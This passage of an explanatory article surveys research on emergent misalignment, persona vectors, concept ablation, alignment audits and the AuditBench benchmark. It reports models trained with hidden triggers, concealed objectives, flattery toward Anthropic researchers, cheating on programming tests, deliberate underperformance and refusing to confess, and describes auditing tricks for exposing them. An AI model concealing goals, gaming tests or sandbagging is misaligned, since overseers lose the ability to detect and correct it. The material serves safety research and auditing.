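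The method may have worked better for Anthropic because its models reasoned before answering and probably learned from their own attempts. These smaller experiments didn't use reinforcement learning, so they can't show how much of the problem remains in Anthropic's version.

In one experiment, the training data included 90 personal questions answered with facts from Hitler's life, under the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt. They nearly always did with the training prompt, and some also did when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character. The wording of the instruction mattered more than its meaning, so a tester who tried only prompts that invited bad behaviour could miss such a trigger.

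### Persona vectors and concept ablation

If broad lessons draw on traits that a model already represents, a developer might detect them inside the network. Runjin Chen and others proposed *persona vectors* for this in 2025. As Li and colleagues describe the method, it compares a model's activations under a system prompt that asks it to be evil with those under one that asks it to be kind:

$$v = \bar a_{\text{evil}} - \bar a_{\text{kind}}$$

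Here $\bar a$ is an average over many prompts. If fine-tuning moves the model's activations in the direction of $v$, that is a sign that the model has become more like the evil persona, perhaps before any harmful answer appears.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that these directions form within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3's initial training and can still be used to influence the finished assistant. This supports the idea that fine-tuning on insecure code uses a trait the model already has. But researchers have to choose each trait before measuring it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) extends the list to 53 traits, including 17 for clinical work and 9 for systems that act on their own, but an unwanted goal could still fall outside it.

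Li and colleagues doubt that an evil persona explains emergent misalignment. In all four fine-tuned models they compared, the harmfulness of answers had a strong negative correlation with distance from the insecure-code training data. When they instead prompted models to be evil, the correlation was inconsistent, ranging from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. So fine-tuning doesn't just switch on the persona that the prompt produces. It might still produce a persona that depends on context, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their own results.

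*Concept ablation* goes a step further and removes a direction from the activations. If $u$ is a direction of length 1, the new activations are

$$a' = a - (a \cdot u)\,u.$$

Removing the direction (1, 0) from activations of (3, 4) leaves (0, 4), so later layers receive nothing along that direction. Concept ablation fine-tuning removes the direction for an unwanted concept during training. The model then has to fit the examples without using that concept, which should make it more likely to learn the narrow lesson. In effect, the developer rules out one competing goal by hand instead of collecting feedback against it.

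This requires the right direction. Li and colleagues applied ablation to a finished model, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, after training it on bad medical advice:

| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| Direction found in the same model | 1.30% |
| Direction found in a copy trained on insecure code | 15.28% |

Using the wrong direction more than tripled the problem. Soligo, Turner and others found in 2025 that models trained on different harmful datasets had very similar misalignment directions. Li and colleagues confirm this for datasets in a similar format, such as medical and financial advice, where the average similarity was 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. A developer therefore can't assume that a direction from a known case will work on an unknown one.

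### Four teams and a hidden objective

The methods above look for a problem that someone has already described. In an *alignment audit*, the auditors have to find out whether a model has an unwanted objective without such a description. In a 2025 experiment to test whether this is possible, Samuel Marks and others trained a model to pursue an objective related to reward hacking and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

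The 2025 study introduced a simple way to get around a model's concealment. A chat model learns to hide something when it writes the assistant's part of a conversation, so the auditor can make it write the *user's* next message instead, which may reveal what it has learned to keep out of its answers. Auditors can also remove the chat format and let the model continue plain text.

Three out of four is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the odds in general. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 exercise by Jordan Taylor and others, in which auditors who could only send prompts and read the outputs failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. Human audits are also hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't search for it again.

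### Automated auditors

*AuditBench* uses an AI auditor, which can start afresh each time, to compare methods on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with planted behaviours. The 14 behaviours include flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests, and cheating on programming tests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each one in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it. They then trained the models in two ways not to confess, which gives $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$.

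The auditor is another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions a target model at length and then makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An audit succeeds if any of the ten is right, so even a successful audit may give a developer nine wrong guesses. The auditor investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful audits |
|---|---|
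| None | 35.5% |
| Plain-text continuation, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an existing automated tester | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

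The helper mattered because the auditor used the tools badly by itself. When the auditor had plain-text continuation but no helper, it never tried that tool in two thirds of the audits. Other tools distracted it. A model altered to be more honest often reported faults it didn't have, and the auditor then spent its time investigating them.

Tools that examine activations helped the auditor with some targets. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One behaviour in this group was hostility to AI regulation. The auditor found it in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in 14 with activation oracles, which are models trained to explain another network's activations. On targets with the stronger training, the same kinds of tool made the auditor slightly worse on average.

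For the model that cheated on programming tests, one tool pointed the auditor to features about the format of competitive programming problems. The auditor did not understand this clue, asked general questions about puzzles and code, and failed to identify the cheating.

### Planted objectives and objectives that arise in training

All these success rates come from behaviours that researchers planted, which may be easier to find than behaviours that arose by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this, citing work by Julian Minder and others showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. An objective that formed gradually over many kinds of training might leave a less concentrated trace.

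One of the benchmark's best results may not carry over to goals that models pick up while learning to pass flawed tests. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely noticed this in conversation. When a tool made the models write users' messages, they invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the auditor succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models trained less strongly against confessing. These messages resembled the training material written to plant the behaviour. A goal learned from flawed tests may have no such material behind it.

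The results depended heavily on how the behaviours were planted. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which group, if either, is closer to a model whose objective arose naturally. Planting could even make detection harder in one respect, because these models were trained not to confess, and a model that learned its goal by accident might not be.

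Auditors using the benchmark also know that there is a behaviour to find, and its makers know the right answer. A developer auditing a new model has neither advantage, and must decide when an unsuccessful search is good evidence that nothing is wrong. Models that became misaligned through reward hacking would make more realistic test cases, since nobody wrote examples of the wider behaviour they show.
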